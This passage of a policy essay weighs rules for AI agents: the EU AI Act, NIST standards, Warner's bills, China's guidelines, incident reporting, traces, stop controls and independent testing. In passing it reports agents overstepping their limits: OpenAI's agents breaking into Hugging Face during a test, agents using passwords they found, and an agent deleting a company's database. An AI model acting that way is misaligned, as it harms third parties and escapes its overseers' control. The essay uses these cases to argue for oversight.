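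IMDA worked with companies on the case studies, which are better evidence that the measures are practical than that they prevent failures. For example, Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but its case study doesn't include an error rate.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The companies that most need the advice can therefore ignore it until something goes wrong. The framework is also aimed mainly at adopters, who can't repair a model. But guidance can be changed quickly, and a court could later use it to decide what a careful adopter would have done.

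### The EU AI Act's binding duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education. The "provider" under the Act is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which is usually the agent developer. The "deployer" is the adopter.

If an agent screens job applicants, its provider must test its accuracy and robustness, design it to record events automatically, and build in ways for people to override and stop it. The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint trained overseers with the authority to intervene, and suspend the system if it appears dangerous. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

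The Act divides these duties sensibly between the two companies, but it fits agents badly in other ways. It classifies a system mainly by its purpose, although an agent's danger also depends on its permissions. A coding agent that can delete a company's database usually doesn't count as high-risk under the Act, and neither does a refund agent with access to the shop's whole account. The Act also largely exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but agents can cause harm during tests, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

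General-purpose agents can also leave small firms with duties they could never fulfil. If a small firm uses its AI office assistant to rank job applications, it may change the system's purpose so much that the firm becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The agent's developer could prevent this by blocking such uses or by accepting those duties itself.

The oversight rule requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. The experiments with reviewers showed that awareness doesn't make people notice errors, so regulators should ask for the share of planted errors that overseers catch. For most systems, the record-keeping rule doesn't specify whether a log must include a tool's description or what the approver saw, the details that explained the €4,000 refund.

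The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. This is a fair reason for delay, since a company can't prove that it meets an undefined standard. However, the delay also makes rejected job applicants wait at least 16 months longer for the protection.

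### American technical standards

NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the initiative's themes are the identity and permissions of agents, connections between different companies' agents, and testing. Pillsbury expects the work to influence what buyers require of suppliers. A large customer can demand compliance in a contract, so a voluntary standard can become nearly compulsory without a new law.

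Early in the initiative, NIST asked for comments on agent security, and the paper on agent identity by Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project, not a finished standard. The most useful result for lawmakers would be shared definitions of a failure, a violation and a successful run. Companies that can spare staff for standards meetings will have the most influence, so NIST should make sure that smaller adopters and people harmed by agents are represented.

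### Senator Warner's bill and China's guidelines

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would let people appoint an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large platforms, which would have to give registered agents the same access as the user. The June draft defined large platforms as those with more than 50 million monthly US users, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*.

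In return, suppliers of these agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid conflicts of interest, protect data and keep auditable records. Users couldn't waive these protections. Suppliers would register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register for breaking the rules.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) sees a possible benefit in agents that help people find better deals and avoid manipulative designs. But the bill would require platforms to admit more outside software, which may give attackers more ways in. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss if an agent misunderstands an instruction and books a hotel that is far too expensive. The bill covers agents that work for consumers, so it would do little about Cursor or the shop's refund agent.

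The prospects for AI safety and liability legislation are uncertain. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that an objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill around the end of September. Around the same time, the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the bill as at odds with much of Hawley's party and the White House.

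China's government has moved faster, but with a different aim. On 8 May 2026 three state bodies, including the internet regulator, issued guidelines to standardise agents and promote their development, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first Chinese policy to treat agents separately from the models inside them.

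PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites an analysis by the news outlet Caixin linking the guidelines to a government target of more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. An agency with that target has a reason to overlook failures that would slow adoption. The guidelines are a policy document, so penalties would have to come from other laws or later rules.

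### Incident reporting

Incident reports could warn other companies about a failure before it happens to them. If the law had required OpenAI to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, someone outside the company could have questioned the July test before it started.

Reporting would take little of a large developer's staff time. If each report took two working days, one employee could report all of the roughly 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI in less than a year. Developers' stronger objection is that people suing them could use the reports as evidence. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and their regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

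A reporting law meant to prevent AI accidents should explicitly cover near misses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it counts losing control of a model as one only if this causes death or injury. Its other categories might cover some near misses. In the Senate, Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would create only a voluntary reporting system, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows that S. 5061, another Senate bill on tracking AI incidents, went to committee in July.

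A better rule would require model developers and agent developers to report serious harm, any escape from a test environment, and any case where an agent destroys live data without being asked to. They should also report roughly how many runs their agents made, so that regulators can estimate failure rates. Small adopters could report voluntarily through a short form in the product.

### Mandatory traces and stop controls

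Without a trace, the shop can't show whether a bad tool description or a model error caused the €4,000 refund. A law could require a trace for any agent that can move money, delete data or make important decisions about people. The law should specify what investigators must be able to reconstruct, including what the agent was authorized to do and what approvers saw. It should leave the file format to industry, because the common formats keep changing. If a company failed to keep a required trace, a court could presume that the trace would have supported the claimant.

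Privacy is a better objection to keeping records than storage costs, so the law should allow early deletion of sensitive content. Volunteers who publish agents for free could also reasonably object to a duty to keep records of other people's use. For those agents, the duty should fall on whoever runs them as a business.

Stop controls address a different failure, in which people notice the problem but can't end it. They cost little to build into a new product, though an abrupt stop could leave payments or repairs half-finished. PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for a legally required stop button to help. A short delay on permanent deletions would have saved it. Most proposals place duties on the companies that build or use agents, but the most useful duty in this case would fall on infrastructure providers. They may object that customers expect immediate deletion,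 especially of leaked or illegal material, so the rule would need exceptions that only a person can request.

### Registration and independent testing

Registration would help people find whoever is responsible for an agent that harmed them. A register of every agent would soon be out of date, because a company may start thousands of agents in a day and close them within minutes. Registering suppliers, as Warner proposes, is more practical. Small suppliers and open-source projects could object that they would need a government agency's permission to compete. A registration form that takes an hour to complete is a reasonable burden, but an expensive certificate could protect the largest companies from competition.

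Independent testing would avoid relying on developers, who have an interest in reporting good results, though it is expensive, requires access to commercial secrets and can be done by only a few qualified evaluators. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Such testing could reveal a model's general tendency to misuse passwords. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the law would also need rules for containing and monitoring tests. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, which makes such a law less likely.

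Compulsory outside testing is worth the expense for the few models that most agents depend on, and perhaps for agent products with thousands of customers. Requiring it of every business would mostly produce paperwork.

### The case against early or detailed rules

Detailed rules can make a weak safeguard compulsory. In 2025, a legislator might reasonably have required a person to approve every risky command from a coding agent. In a later experiment by Anthropic, an automatic check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. A company bound by such a rule would have had to keep using human approval even after finding a better safeguard.

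Compliance also has fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. If a rule costs €50,000 a year to follow, a developer with 100 customers has to charge each one €500 a year to cover it, while a developer with 10,000 customers has to charge only €5. These are good arguments against prescribing methods, but they are much less convincing against requiring results, such as being able to reconstruct a payment or cut off an agent's access, because a company can meet those requirements with whatever technology works best.

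In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) emphasise reforming institutions instead. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue for reform because they think changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

For agents, resilience would include backups outside the agent's reach, payment services that can reverse mistakes and staff who can work without the agent. These measures also help against hackers and human error, so they are worth having even if predictions about AI turn out wrong. But resilience can shift the work of protection onto potential victims. Hugging Face shouldn't have to pay for defences against OpenAI's tests while OpenAI saves money on containment, so resilience should supplement developers' duties.

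### When the regulator is partly at fault

A regulator shares responsibility for a failure that it had the powers and information to prevent. Unclear rules are the simplest example. If a law requires "appropriate oversight" and the regulator never explains the term, a shop may honestly believe that 1,000 approvals a week by one employee are enough. The shop is still responsible for ignoring obvious signs of trouble, but the regulator could have corrected the misunderstanding for every shop at once.

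A regulator that lacks expertise depends on the companies it supervises. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the safety approval of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. After the first of two fatal crashes, the regulator predicted more accidents if nothing changed, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A congressional investigation in 2020 blamed both Boeing and the regulator. An AI regulator that can't read a trace or repeat a test would be in a similar position, so a legislature that creates new duties without paying for engineers shares the blame when oversight fails.

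The agency's least excusable failure would be to ignore the reports it receives. Suppose ten developers report that their agents used passwords they happened to find, nobody at the agency reads the reports, and an eleventh developer's agent then uses such a password to delete a hospital's records. Only the agency could have seen the pattern. The eleventh developer would still be responsible too, because it should have tested for the problem anyway.

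Injured people can rarely get compensation from a regulator. American law generally protects the federal government from claims over policy judgments, partly so that officials don't make every decision with a lawsuit in mind. EU law is stricter in one respect, because a country that fails to implement a directive on time may have to compensate people who lose rights as a result. This could matter for any country that misses the December 2026 deadline for the new product liability directive.

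Public scrutiny is usually a more practical remedy. An AI regulator could publish how many incident reports it received, how long it took to read them and what it did about the serious ones. A separate body should investigate major failures, because a regulator is unlikely to be the best judge of its own mistakes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and can criticise the aviation regulator. It makes public recommendations, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond. An AI investigator would need the same independence, and the power to demand records from the regulator as well as the companies.
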